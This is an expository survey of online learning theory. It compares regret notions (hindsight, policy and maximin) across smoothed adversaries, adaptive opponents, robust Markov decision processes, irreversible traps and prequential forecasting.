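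Smoothed adversaries are the most studied case. Nature must choose a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of some fixed base distribution, where σ is between 0 and 1. With σ = 1, nature has to use the base distribution itself, and as σ approaches 0, the constraint disappears. Most of this work restricts only the questions that nature asks and leaves the correct answers arbitrary. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari found that this restriction is enough, because how nature chooses the questions determines how hard the problem is.

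Under this limit, nature's strategy of repeatedly halving an interval and asking about its midpoint no longer works against the threshold experts. With a uniform base distribution and σ = 0.01, the interval is about 0.001 wide after ten halvings, and nature can place at most a 10% chance on it. After a few more halvings, almost every question falls outside the interval, where all the thresholds that fit the earlier answers agree.

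Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove a general regret bound of order √(Td ln(T/(dσ))), up to logarithms and a smaller term, and a nearly matching lower bound. Here d is the experts' VC dimension, the largest number of questions on which the panel contains every possible combination of yes and no answers. For thresholds d is 1, because no threshold assigns yes to a number and no to a larger one. With thresholds, 10,000 rounds and σ = 0.01, the bound is about 370 if we ignore constants, compared with 5,000 against an unrestricted nature.

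The hard part of the proof is that nature may adapt its questions to everything that has happened. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine drawing a batch of roughly 1/σ points from the uniform distribution in each round. Because nature's density is limited, they can arrange the draws so that its question is almost certainly one of the points in the batch. The T adaptive questions therefore almost certainly all belong to a larger collection of independent uniform points. If few of those points fall in a region where two similar experts disagree, few of nature's questions can fall there either, and proofs for independent data carry over.

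Kosoy and Pathak point out that the σ-smooth distributions form a credal set, which makes a smoothed adversary a special case of their setting. But they note that the learner in smoothed online learning knows this set, while an infra-Bayesian learner has to find out which of her hypotheses is true. They also note that smoothed online learning measures regret against the best expert in hindsight, which they regard as a harder standard than the worst-case value of the true hypothesis.

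The learner does not always need to know the set. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2024) gives an algorithm that needs neither the base distribution nor σ. Its regret is of order √(dT/σ) up to logarithmic factors, which is essentially optimal in general. Not knowing the base distribution therefore replaces log(1/σ) in the bound with 1/σ. With the figures used for the thresholds, the bound rises from about 370 to 1,000, again ignoring constants.

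Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, allow any set of permitted distributions and ask which combinations of experts and sets let a learner succeed. Roughly, she can succeed unless nature can keep placing a substantial probability on regions where the remaining experts disagree, for arbitrarily many rounds. For linear classifiers, which answer yes on one side of a flat surface, she can succeed exactly when she could do so after projecting the questions onto each line separately, where the classifiers become thresholds. For these classifiers, one algorithm succeeds for every permitted set where success is possible, without knowing which set nature uses. Whether such an algorithm exists for every panel of experts is open.

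So the learner's ignorance of the set only partly separates the two theories. The clearer differences are the standard of comparison and the fact that an infra-Bayesian credal set may depend on what the learner does, as the doctor's doses change the chances of the symptoms.

### The guarantees side by side

| Theory | Nature's freedom | Standard of comparison | Feedback | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
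|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Any losses, which may depend on past rounds | Best fixed action or expert in hindsight | Every action's loss, or only the learner's own | Losses between 0 and 1, and a limited number of actions | Regret of at most √(T ln N / 2) with full feedback, or √(2TK ln K) when the learner sees only her own loss |
| Betting as a test | Any outcomes | The announced prices | Outcomes | A bettor who may trade at the prices and never goes into debt | If the prices are right, his capital ever reaches C with probability at most 1/C |
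| Defensive forecasting | Any outcomes | Tests chosen in advance, such as calibration | Outcomes | Continuous tests, or a forecaster who randomizes | The forecasts pass the tests, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the events |
| Smoothed adversaries | Questions of limited density, with any answers | Best fixed expert in hindsight | The question before each prediction and the answer after it | A panel of finite VC dimension d | Regret of order √(Td ln(1/σ)) if the learner knows the base distribution, √(Td/σ) if not, up to logarithms |
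| Infra-Bayesian theory | Any distribution in the credal set for the action taken | Maximin value of the true hypothesis | The full outcome of the learner's own action | At least one hypothesis in the class is true | For robust linear bandits, regret that grows like √T and with the dimension of the class, whatever the number of actions |

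## When nature reacts to what the learner does

The walker's umbrella has no effect on the weather, so she would have had the same days whatever she carried. But many opponents react to what the learner does, as when a rival firm responds to a price cut or a person who has been cheated stops cooperating. Hindsight regret is calculated by scoring every alternative on the outcomes that actually occurred. If those outcomes were a response to the learner's behaviour, the best alternative's score may be a total that nobody could have achieved.

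*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) formalizes this by having nature choose all its loss functions before play begins. This does not weaken nature, because the loss in round t may depend on all the learner's actions up to that round. An adaptive adversary may use all of these actions, an oblivious adversary uses only the current one, and an adversary with memory m uses the current action and the m before it. A penalty for switching actions, for example, requires a memory of 1.

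### Tit-for-tat and hindsight regret

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The learner's payoffs are:

| Learner's move | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the opponent does. Now suppose the game lasts T rounds and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then repeating the learner's previous move. A learner who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of T + 4. A learner who always cooperates earns 3T. Over 100 rounds, the totals are 104 and 300.

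Hindsight regret reverses this ranking. Tit-for-tat cooperated once against the defector and then defected T − 1 times. Cooperating against those moves would have earned 3 in total, so the defector has no regret. Tit-for-tat cooperated with the cooperator every time. Defecting against those moves would have earned 5T, so the cooperator has a regret of 2T, even though tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

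Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can lower her hindsight regret either by doing well or by provoking nature into treating every alternative badly, as the defector does.

Low-regret algorithms also end up defecting in almost every round. Each time the learner cooperates, she adds at least 1 to her regret against always defecting. If her expected hindsight regret is at most R, she therefore cooperates at most R times on average. Cooperating lowers her payoff by at least 1 in that round and raises it by at most 4 in the next, so her expected total over T rounds is at most T + 4 + 3R. For exponential weights over a million rounds, with payoffs from 0 to 5, R is about 2,940. Her expected total is then at most about 1.01 million, compared with 3 million from always cooperating.

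Two such learners do no better against each other. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that if both players keep their hindsight regret low, average play can settle only on mutual defection. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, each player then earns 0.2 a round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each.

### Policy regret

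Policy regret replaces the imaginary comparison with one that could have happened. Write f_t(x₁, …, x_t) for the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to x_t. The learner's policy regret is

E[f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₁, x₂) + … + f_T(x₁, …, x_T)] − min over y of [f₁(y) + f₂(y, y) + … + f_T(y, …, y)].

The second bracket is what the learner would have lost by playing y from the start, with nature reacting to y. Hindsight regret instead puts y only in the last position and keeps her actual actions in the earlier ones. Against an oblivious adversary, the earlier positions don't affect the loss, so the two regrets are equal.

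| Learner against tit-for-tat | Total payoff | Hindsight regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | T + 4 | 0 | 2T − 4 |
| Always cooperates | 3T | 2T | 0 |

No learner can keep both hindsight regret and policy regret low here. By the bound on total payoff above, if hindsight regret is at most R, then policy regret is at least 2T − 4 − 3R.

### Why nature's memory has to be limited

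Policy regret is the more sensible standard, but much harder to meet. Arora and colleagues prove that for every learner there is an adaptive adversary against which her policy regret grows in proportion to T. Suppose the learner's first action is y with probability p. Nature sets her loss to 1 in every later round if she began with y, and to 0 in all other cases. Her expected loss is p(T − 1), while always playing another action would have given a loss of 0. With two actions, nature can choose a y for which p is at least one half, so her policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2. Her hindsight regret is zero, because after the first round the loss no longer depends on what she does.

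Nature can also exploit a particular algorithm even when the learner's first move does not trap her. Suppose nature runs a copy of Exp3 on the learner's record and sets each arm's loss to the probability that the copy gives it. Exp3 is an algorithm for learners who see only their own losses. If the learner uses it, her probabilities drift towards an even spread, and with two arms she loses about one half per round indefinitely. If she always played one arm, the copy would see losses only on that arm and lower its probability, so her loss per round would fall towards zero.

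A bound on nature's memory rules out both constructions. The remedy is to act in blocks. The learner takes any algorithm with low hindsight regret, plays each action it chooses for τ rounds in a row, and feeds it the average loss of the block as if the block were a single round. Against an adversary with memory m, only the first m rounds of a block still depend on the previous block. In the remaining rounds nature reacts exactly as it would if the learner had always played this action. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret over T rounds is at most

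τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The three terms account for the algorithm's own regret, the rounds at the start of each block, and an unfinished block at the end. For Exp3, a block length of order T^(1/3) gives a total of order T^(2/3).

Tit-for-tat has a memory of 1. For Exp3 with two actions and a million rounds, Arora and colleagues would set the block length to about 47. A block of defection earns about 1 a round and a block of cooperation about 3, so cooperation now gives the algorithm the higher payoff. The bound guarantees at least about 2.79 a round, and the algorithm needs to observe only its own payoffs.

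The 2012 paper left open whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate. According to *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024), Dekel and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for bandits in 2014.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues question whether a memory bound is realistic, because in a repeated game one early move can change play long afterwards, even if every player remembers only a little. For example, if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake in the first round, the other copies the defection in the second, the first copies it back in the third, and they take turns defecting for ever, although neither remembers more than one round.

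They also find it too restrictive to compare the learner only with fixed actions. Their measure, Repeated Policy Regret, compares the learner with strategies that can respond to the history and change over time, so two tit-for-tat players have low regret. This regret also grows linearly in the worst case, and to keep it small they have to require that all players behave similarly after similar histories and limit how much the comparison strategy varies.

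### Tit-for-tat as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis

Infra-Bayesian theory lets nature react to everything the learner has done, but it doesn't handle tit-for-tat when applied to single rounds. A true hypothesis has to allow for nature's reply after every possible history, and tit-for-tat cooperates after some histories and defects after others, whatever the learner does in the current round. The credal set of each action must therefore contain both replies and, because it is convex, every mixture of them. Cooperating then guarantees 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so the maximin value is 1 and a learner who always defects has no maximin regret.

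A one-round hypothesis cannot describe how the opponent reacts to earlier moves. Making the rounds longer solves this. Appel and Kosoy note that their setting covers this case if a round is a whole episode of play, an action is a policy for the episode, and an outcome is the full record of what happened.

Tit-for-tat satisfies the hypothesis "after the first move of an episode, the opponent copies my previous move", which places no limit on the opponent's first move. In the worst case, the opponent opens by defecting. If an episode has ten moves, the best plan is to cooperate for nine moves and defect on the last, which earns 0, then 3 on each of eight moves, then 5. The maximin value is 29 per episode, or 2.9 per move, instead of 1. With episodes of H moves it is 3H − 1 per episode, so the per-move loss from not modelling what happens between episodes shrinks as episodes get longer.

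The learner now has many more actions, with 1,024 fixed lists of ten moves and 2¹⁰²³ plans that can respond to the opponent's earlier moves in the episode. A bound that grows with the square root of the number of actions, as Exp3's does, is useless at that scale. Any useful guarantee must use the structure the plans share.

### Robust Markov decision processes

States are the usual way to describe such structure. In a Markov decision process, the learner moves through an episode of H steps. At each step she is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions. The state and action determine the probabilities of her reward and next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces those probabilities with a credal set, from which nature may choose differently every time. Against tit-for-tat, two states are enough, "I cooperated last" and "I defected last". In the first state, cooperating earns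 3 and keeps the learner there, while defecting earns 5 and moves her to the second. In the second state, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1.

One could still ask the learner to compete with the best fixed policy in hindsight, judged by what it would have earned against nature's choices in each episode. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is infeasible when episodes are long. The paper studies two-player games with states, called Markov games, in which the learner can't see her opponent's moves. For any episode length H there is such a game, with at most two states per step and two actions for the learner, in which her hindsight regret after T episodes is at least of order √(2^H × T) or T, whichever is smaller.

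The game resembles a combination lock whose combination is a fixed, hidden string of H bits. At each step, one of two states lies on the path to the reward, and the opponent picks which one at random in every episode. A wrong move takes the learner off the path, but because the states are random, she can't tell this from the states she sees. She finds out whether she had every bit right only from the reward at the end, so she is in effect playing a bandit with 2^H arms. With 20 steps there are about a million combinations, and her regret stays proportional to T until the number of episodes is on the order of a million.

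The best fixed policy in hindsight uses the correct combination, which makes it a demanding standard. The maximin value is a less demanding one, because an opponent who drew a new combination for every episode would leave each plan with one chance in 2^H of being right. The maximin value is therefore almost no higher than what a wrong guess earns.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that competing with the best fixed policy remains intractable even if the learner sees the opponent's moves and the opponent switches among only a few policies. The learner can achieve regret of order √T if the opponent reveals his whole policy and either he chooses among few policies or the learner is compared with few.

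Policy regret is similarly hard to minimize. Nguyen-Tang and Arora let the opponent respond to the learner's policies and let her see his moves. Her regret is linear if his memory is unlimited. If he has no memory but may change his policy between episodes, it can still be exponential in H. Even an opponent who remembers only the current policy and always reacts to it by the same rule can force regret of order min(A^(HS), T), because his reactions to two nearly identical policies may be unrelated. To get √T regret, they have to assume that he reacts similarly to similar policies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the √T rate to games whose state the learner can't fully see, and proves it optimal up to logarithms and problem-dependent factors. It leaves opponents whose reactions change over time for future work.

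### From T^(2/3) to √T

After their lower bound, Tian and colleagues turn to the maximin value, which in these games equals the value at a Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm runs a separate exponential-weights learner for every state at every step, and scores an action by its immediate reward plus an estimate of the next state's value. It never estimates the opponent's moves, so its regret bound, of order H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3) ignoring logarithms, does not depend on how many moves the opponent has. The algorithm also runs quickly.

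The estimates of what later states are worth are the weak point. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a two-step game in which the loss at the second step is 0 for most of the run and then becomes 1. Suppose the run lasts a million episodes and the change comes 10,000 episodes before the end. The running average of the loss at the second step then never rises above 0.01. At the first step, the learner therefore estimates a total loss of at most 100 from the second step over those last episodes, when the real loss is 10,000, so she has no reason to avoid the state.

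Forgetting old data faster reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. If the estimates effectively use W episodes' worth of data, the lag adds about W to the regret and the noise adds about T/√W. These terms are equal at W = T^(2/3), which again gives regret of order T^(2/3). Liu, Luo and colleagues prove that one algorithm of this type does suffer regret of that order.

Appel and Kosoy avoid the problem by estimating whole episodes. Their general theorem combines the betting market with the decision-estimation coefficient. They apply it to robust Markov decision processes and obtain regret of order H√(S³AT), assuming, roughly, that an episode's total reward is at most 1.

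The class of all such processes is too large for the market, because credal sets can have any convex shape. Each process is therefore replaced with a much simpler surrogate. For every step and state, the surrogate gives one recommended action and a lower bound on that action's expected reward plus an assigned value for the next state. It places no constraint on the other actions. If the original process is true, so is the surrogate, because its constraints are weaker, and low regret against the surrogate implies low regret against the original. For tit-for-tat, it would be enough to know what the recommended move guarantees in each of the two states.

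On a common scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller than the 2020 bound only after about S⁷A episodes. With ten states and four actions, that is about 40 million episodes.

The two results also differ in when nature moves. In the games of Tian and colleagues, both players move at once, so a learner who randomizes can prevent her opponent from predicting her action. In a robust Markov decision process, as elsewhere in infra-Bayesian theory, nature chooses after seeing the learner's action, so the same game can have a lower maximin value. Appel and Kosoy treat the simultaneous games as a special case of their framework, but their theorem for tabular processes seems to guarantee only the lower value in such games. That would explain why Liu, Luo and colleagues describe their √T bound, which covers simultaneous moves, as the first of its kind.

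Their benchmark is also somewhat stronger. It is the maximin value against an opponent restricted to the mixed moves he used during the run. If he never changes his policy, this equals the reward of the best policy in hindsight. A few bad episodes can still lower it, as 100 rainier days lowered the walker's benchmark.

| Result | Standard of comparison | Regret after T episodes, ignoring logarithms | Efficient algorithm? |
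|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, lower bound | Best fixed policy in hindsight | At least √(2^H × T), or T if smaller | None can exist |
| Tian and colleagues, algorithm | Maximin value, simultaneous moves | H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | Maximin value, nature moves second | H√(S³AT), total reward at most 1 | No |
| Liu, Luo and colleagues | Maximin value against the moves actually used | H^(3/2)S√(AT), with S counting the states of all steps | No |

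Neither √T algorithm is practical. The method of Liu, Luo and colleagues keeps a weight for every candidate table of future losses, and there can be up to (HT + 1)^S tables. For ten steps with ten states each and a million episodes, that is about 10⁷⁰⁰. Appel and Kosoy ask whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret. They cite one that does when the learner can see her opponent's moves, but they consider that assumption unnatural, since nature's "move" is usually whatever part of the world the learner has no model of. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learner is for single-step linear problems, so it doesn't settle the question.

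### Irreversible actions

Every positive result in this section relies on a condition that keeps a mistake from doing permanent damage. An adversary with bounded memory forgets the mistake, and a new episode starts from the same state as the last. Without some such condition, learning can fail even with only two hypotheses. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which the learner's first move sends her forever to heaven, where every round gives the highest reward, or to hell, where every round gives the lowest. In one environment, move *a* leads to heaven and move *b* to hell, and in the other the two moves are swapped.

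Suppose rewards are 1 and 0. If the learner plays *a* with probability p, she expects to earn pT in the first environment and (1 − p)T in the second. Someone who knew the environment would earn T in either. The learner's expected shortfall is therefore at least T/2 in at least one of the two, for any horizon T. This shortfall is her policy regret, and also her maximin regret if the hypotheses describe whole histories.

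In hell, the learner satisfies both weaker guarantees even though every action there earns 0. Her hindsight regret is zero because no other action would have earned more. A one-round hypothesis that is true of either environment has to allow a reward of 0 after any action, so its maximin value is 0, and she meets that standard too.

Traps can also arise in a T-round prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one opponent always cooperates, and another cooperates until the learner first defects and then defects for ever. The learner can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends the second opponent's cooperation. If she first defects in round n, she gives up at least 2(n − 1) against the first opponent, and at least 2T − 2n − 2 against the second compared with always cooperating. The two policy regrets add up to at least 2T − 4, so one of them is at least T − 2.

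Dividing the game into episodes doesn't help here, because the second opponent's grudge outlasts the episode. Appel and Kosoy allow effects of this kind, and one of their examples is a robot whose past behaviour changes how people treat it. But a hypothesis must hold after every history, including those in which the learner has already defected. The strongest true hypothesis about the grudging opponent therefore allows him to defect all the time, and its maximin value is 1 per move. Because the possibility of lasting damage lowers the standard in this way, a learner who defects at once and earns 1 a move from then on has no maximin regret.

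The usual response is to assume that traps do not exist. Matolcsi describes a broad class of infra-Bayesian hypotheses that is learnable because the learner can always get from any state to any other, whatever nature does within its limits. Arora and colleagues compare their memory bound to a condition Ryabko and Hutter studied in 2008, that the environment must allow rapid recovery from mistakes. Matolcsi says that the real world is full of traps, "most notably death", and that what an agent should do when there may be traps is a big open question that infra-Bayesian theory doesn't try to answer.

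A prior gives the learner a reason to choose one action, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If she thinks *a* leads to heaven with probability 0.9, she should play *a*, but she still expects to fall short by 0.1T. Without a prior, she faces one of Wald's decision problems with no observations. The minimax solution is to toss a fair coin, which earns T/2 on average in either environment, and she can't correct the result in later rounds.

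## Whether learning can do without a true probabilistic model

The regret bound for exponential weights holds on every sequence of losses, whether or not a probability distribution produced it. It is tempting to conclude that learning needs no true model of the world. The argument has three steps:

1. The guarantee holds on every sequence that nature can produce.
2. It therefore holds under every distribution over sequences, and the learner need not know or assume any of them.
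3. So learning does not require a true probabilistic model.

The first step is a theorem that holds under certain conditions, and the second follows from it. Whether the third holds depends on what learning means. If learning means having a loss close to that of the best expert, the conclusion only restates the guarantee. If learning means predicting well, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a learner whose experts are all wrong half the time can have no regret and still be wrong half the time.

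### Past performance and the next round

Perdomo and Recht illustrate the gap with a basketball player's free throws. An analyst who forecasts the next shot from the player's success rate so far computes that rate and assumes it will continue. She can compute the rate regardless of how the next shot relates to the earlier ones, but she cannot determine from the past shots how long it will last. Perdomo and Recht call the assumption "fundamentally unrelated to any formal guarantees" about online algorithms.

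Suppose the player makes 800 of 1,000 shots, injures a shoulder, and makes 300 of the next 1,000. Under squared error, an analyst who always guesses the running average has a total regret of at most about 34. But regret is measured against the best single guess for all 2,000 shots, which is 55%, and the player's actual rate was 80% before the injury and 30% after it.

Extending the guarantee to new data requires a further assumption, such as that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The learner runs the same online algorithm through n examples and stores the prediction rule she used in each round. To predict a new example, she picks one of the stored rules at random. She chose each rule before seeing that round's example, and the new example comes from the same distribution, so her expected loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most her regret divided by n.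 With ten experts, squared error and 1,000 examples, the excess is at most 0.00115.

### The inductive assumption in the choice of experts

Without a fixed distribution, the learner has to hope that one of her experts will do well. Including every possible expert doesn't solve this problem. She could appoint one expert for each of the 2^T sequences of T bits and start them with equal weights. In every round, half of the experts who have been right so far would predict a 1 and the other half a 0, so her mixture would forecast 50%, even after a thousand 1s in a row. Her regret bound under log loss, which is ln N for N experts, would be T ln 2, exactly the loss from always forecasting 50%.

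She has to leave some experts out, or give them much less weight, and this choice contains her inductive assumption. The usual reply is that the assumption need not be very restrictive, because the regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. Over 10,000 rounds of predicting bits, she can include about 5 × 10²¹ experts and still keep her expected regret below 0.05 per round.

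The panel is enormous, but its experts predict well on only a tiny share of the possible sequences of 10,000 bits. Any one expert errs at most 40% of the time on fewer than one in 10⁸⁷ of these sequences, and at least one of the 5 × 10²¹ experts does so on fewer than one in 10⁶⁵. Counting all sequences equally amounts to modelling the world as a fair coin, and nobody believes that weather or free throws behave like that. The count shows that the learner's hope is a substantial belief about the world, but not that it is misplaced.

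Believing that some expert will perform well is weaker than assuming realizability, because an expert can perform well without being right about how the data arise, and even without anyone understanding why. The learner also limits the damage if this belief is mistaken. If she includes among the experts whatever rule she would otherwise have followed, she will do at most slightly worse than that rule, even if all the other experts fail. Wald's statistician has no such protection, because the theory puts no limit on her risk if the true distribution lies outside her class Ω.

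### Random numbers and bounded losses

The theorem in the first step requires a learner who predicts bits to use random numbers that nature can't foresee, so she still needs one true probability distribution, that of her random numbers. If she uses a pseudo-random generator and nature has discovered its starting value, she is again a deterministic predictor, and nature can make her err in every round. Under squared error or log loss, she doesn't need random numbers.

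Perdomo and Recht need a stronger assumption about nature for the forecaster who announces upper limits for the daily temperature. To rule out impossibly high and low limits, they require the right coverage within many groups of days, as well as overall. Their forecaster achieves this by choosing at random between two limits that are very close together, such as 20.00 and 20.01 degrees. Nature knows both limits. If it could always produce a temperature between them, the higher limit would hold and the lower one would fail, so the forecaster's errors would no longer cancel. Perdomo and Recht therefore assume that nature doesn't choose the temperature directly but draws it from a distribution that gives narrow intervals little probability. Nature may choose a new distribution every day, in response to everything that has happened so far.

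Losses must also have a known limit. Suppose there are two experts and nature may set a loss of any size. In the first round, it gives a loss of M to the expert with the larger weight and none to the other. The learner's regret is then at least M/2, and M has no upper limit. A learner who rescales her losses to lie between 0 and 1 assumes she knows the largest possible loss in a round. Setting a high limit to be safe weakens the guarantee. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the regret bound is 34 times the limit, so a trader who usually loses about $100 a day but allows for a loss of $1 million has a bound of $34 million.

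### Repetition as the assumption behind prices

The betting theory puts no limit on how nature chooses and needs no panel, but it does need prices. Anyone who relies on those prices tomorrow assumes Cournot's principle. Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, identifies an earlier assumption, that there is an agreed repetitive structure. He argues that this is the crucial question, rather than whether a valid objective model exists. Once a forecaster places the present case in a sequence of others, defensive forecasting can produce probabilities that pass the tests along that sequence.

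Choosing the sequence can be the hard part. A doctor could place a patient among people of the same age, people with the same symptoms or people in the same hospital. She could be calibrated along all three sequences and still get three different probabilities for this patient. None of the theorems includes a rule for choosing among the sequences.

If no sequence stands out, Shafer would stop forecasting and weigh evidence instead. Suppose Joe is reliable with probability 30%, and what he says when he is unreliable may be true or false. Joe says that Glenn has paid his coffee dues. Shafer assigns a degree of belief of 0.3 to the claim that Glenn paid and 0 to the claim that he didn't. In terms of credal sets, the probability that Glenn paid lies between 0.3 and 1.

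This conclusion depends on judging that hearing Joe's statement would not help anyone bet successfully against the 30% figure. That judgement can fail, for example if Joe and Bill are each reliable with probability 70% and contradict each other. They can't both be reliable. If their reliabilities are otherwise independent, this rules out a case that had probability 0.49 and leaves each man's claim with a degree of belief of 0.21/0.51, or about 0.41.

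### What a sharper hypothesis puts at risk

An infra-Bayesian learner can always satisfy the realizability assumption by including the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is true in every world. But that hypothesis guarantees the walker with the umbrella only 0.5 a day, and any hypothesis that guarantees her more could be false.

The table shows how the promise and the risk are connected. Each hypothesis sets an upper limit on the chance of rain, and a bettor testing it may buy rain tickets at that limit. The last column shows what he typically has after 1,000 days if he starts with 1, the chance of rain is 0.35 every day, and he knows this.

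| Hypothesis about the chance of rain | Price of a rain ticket | Guaranteed reward per day | Bettor's capital after 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| At most 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| At most 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | About 320 |
| At most 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | About 3 × 10²⁶ |

When the limit is below one half, the guaranteed reward is one minus the price of a ticket, so a hypothesis can guarantee the walker more only if its tickets are cheaper. Under the first hypothesis a ticket costs 1, so the bettor can never gain and no weather could count against it. The third hypothesis is also false here, but only slightly, and the bettor needs years to show it.

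A walker who includes all four hypotheses earns about 0.6 a day or more in the long run, because the second is true. The two false ones add only a little to her regret bound, which grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. If she had included only the false ones, the theory would guarantee her nothing. Adding a hypothesis thus raises the bound as little as adding an expert does. But a false hypothesis gives no guarantee, whereas a regret bound holds against every expert, however wrong his view of the world.

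Kosoy calls the setting of incomplete models both "partially realizable" and "partially unrealizable". Kosoy notes that if the forecaster cares only about the next observation, some incomplete models reduce to online learning with "sleeping experts", who make forecasts only in certain rounds. One such model is the rule that the second bit of every pair repeats the first. Other incomplete models don't reduce to sleeping experts. For example, a model of the numbers 0 to 3 might specify that the next number is odd but not the chances of 1 and 3.

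### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that she already has the online learner's guarantee, since with equal prior weights on N experts, the log loss of her mixture exceeds the best expert's by at most ln N on every sequence. Perdomo and Recht derive a forecaster for log loss designed only to correct past errors. Working through the algebra shows that it gives the same probability as this Bayesian every day.

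Bayesians and online learners interpret the weights differently. A Bayesian who believes that one of the experts is right treats an expert's prior weight as the probability that this expert is right. An online learner uses the weights to limit her regret, since she can lose at most ln(1/π) more than an expert to whom she gives weight π. She might put half her weight on a simple rule and divide the rest equally among a million elaborate ones. Her regret is then at most 0.7 against the simple rule and 14.5 against any of the others. She can choose these weights even if she is sure that none of the rules is true, whereas a Bayesian who was equally sure and read the weights as probabilities of truth would have to set them all to zero.

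Many Bayesians hold a view called predictivism, which starts with a single probability distribution over the observations and treats its division into models and a prior as a mathematical convenience. De Finetti's theorem is the standard example. If the probabilities someone assigns to an endless run of coin tosses don't depend on the order of the outcomes, they equal a mixture of the probabilities for coins with different biases. The prior over biases then describes her opinion about the tosses, and she need not believe that the coin has a true bias.

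Such a Bayesian can also do without a true model. But she still claims to have a distribution over every possible future, and the textbook rule requires her to get tomorrow's forecast by conditioning today's distribution on what she observes. A forecaster who keeps receiving new maps would find it hard to maintain such a distribution or to follow that rule.

### The prequential principle

Philip Dawid's prequential principle does not require a forecaster to have such a distribution. *Prequential probability* (2009) states that a test should use the forecasts issued and ignore the strategy, if any, behind them. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reproduces Dawid's example of a Chicago weather forecaster who issued 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976. His forecasts match the observed frequencies so well that they can be judged without knowing how he made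 them.

The same paper takes a stronger version from Dawid and Vovk. It requires that the criterion for success not depend on which probability law nature follows, as long as the forecaster's probabilities agree with that law. One statistic that roughly meets this requirement can be computed from the forecasts and outcomes alone. It is the number of wet days minus the sum of the forecasts, divided by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p), where p is each day's forecast probability of rain. If the forecasts are the correct conditional probabilities, the statistic is approximately standard normal after many uncertain days, whatever the law. With 40 wet days and 100 forecasts of 30%, it is 2.18. If half the forecasts were 10% and half were 50%, it would be 2.43.

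Models can be compared by how well they predict, without assuming that any of them is true. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes Dawid's method, which turns each model into a forecaster that predicts the next outcome from the data so far, using a Bayesian posterior or a parameter estimate. The method selects the model whose forecasts have the smallest accumulated loss. Unlike cross-validation, it predicts each outcome exactly once and never uses later data to predict earlier data.

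Partial forecasts fit the principle too. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) studies a forecaster who commits to only some bets. It derives a penalty for failure that depends only on his commitments in the situations that actually arose.

In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the prequential principle "rather vague" and more of a meta-principle than a principle. He thinks it is unavoidable in the game-theoretic approach, because the forecasts and outcomes are all there is to compare. One drawback is that an ignorant forecaster can pass any prequential test he knows in advance.

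### The diachronic Bayesian

A Bayesian who adopts this view still needs to explain how forecasts made on different days should fit together. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) starts with a forecaster who each morning announces a probability distribution over the weather on all remaining days. Under Bayesian conditioning, tomorrow's distribution would be today's conditioned on whether it rained today. This is right only if the forecaster learned nothing else, but a weather service also has data from stations around the globe.

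The usual defence of conditioning is that anyone who violates it can be made to accept bets that may lose and can't win. Vovk shows that this defence fails if the forecaster may also learn things besides the outcomes. If the forecasts in a record of outcomes and forecasts always gave every possible future some probability, then there is a probability distribution, with hidden information, under which those forecasts were the correct conditional probabilities and the record had a positive chance of occurring.

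Suppose the forecast for rain on Sunday is 30% on Monday and 80% on Tuesday. The change makes sense if the forecaster was awaiting a report that had a one-in-four chance of raising the forecast to 80% and would otherwise lower it to about 13%.

Sceptic, the forecaster's opponent, can still make money from erratic forecasts. Suppose the forecast chance of rain on Sunday is 30% on Monday, 80% on Tuesday, 30% on Wednesday, 80% on Thursday and 30% on Friday. On Monday, Sceptic spends all his capital on rain tickets at 0.30 each, and he sells them on Tuesday at 0.80. He then spends the proceeds, at 0.20 each, on tickets that pay if Sunday is dry, and sells those on Wednesday at 0.70. After repeating both trades he has about 87 times his starting capital, before Sunday's weather is known. Hidden information could justify every one of these changes in the forecast, but if it did, the probability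 of Sceptic doing this well would be at most 1/87, by Ville's inequality.

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) stresses that good calibration alone does not show that a forecaster has a coherent joint distribution. Vovk's result implies that finding such a distribution afterwards would mean little, because almost any finite record fits one. Coherence therefore gives little reason to trust a sequence of forecasts, and evidence that they are reliable has to come from testing them.

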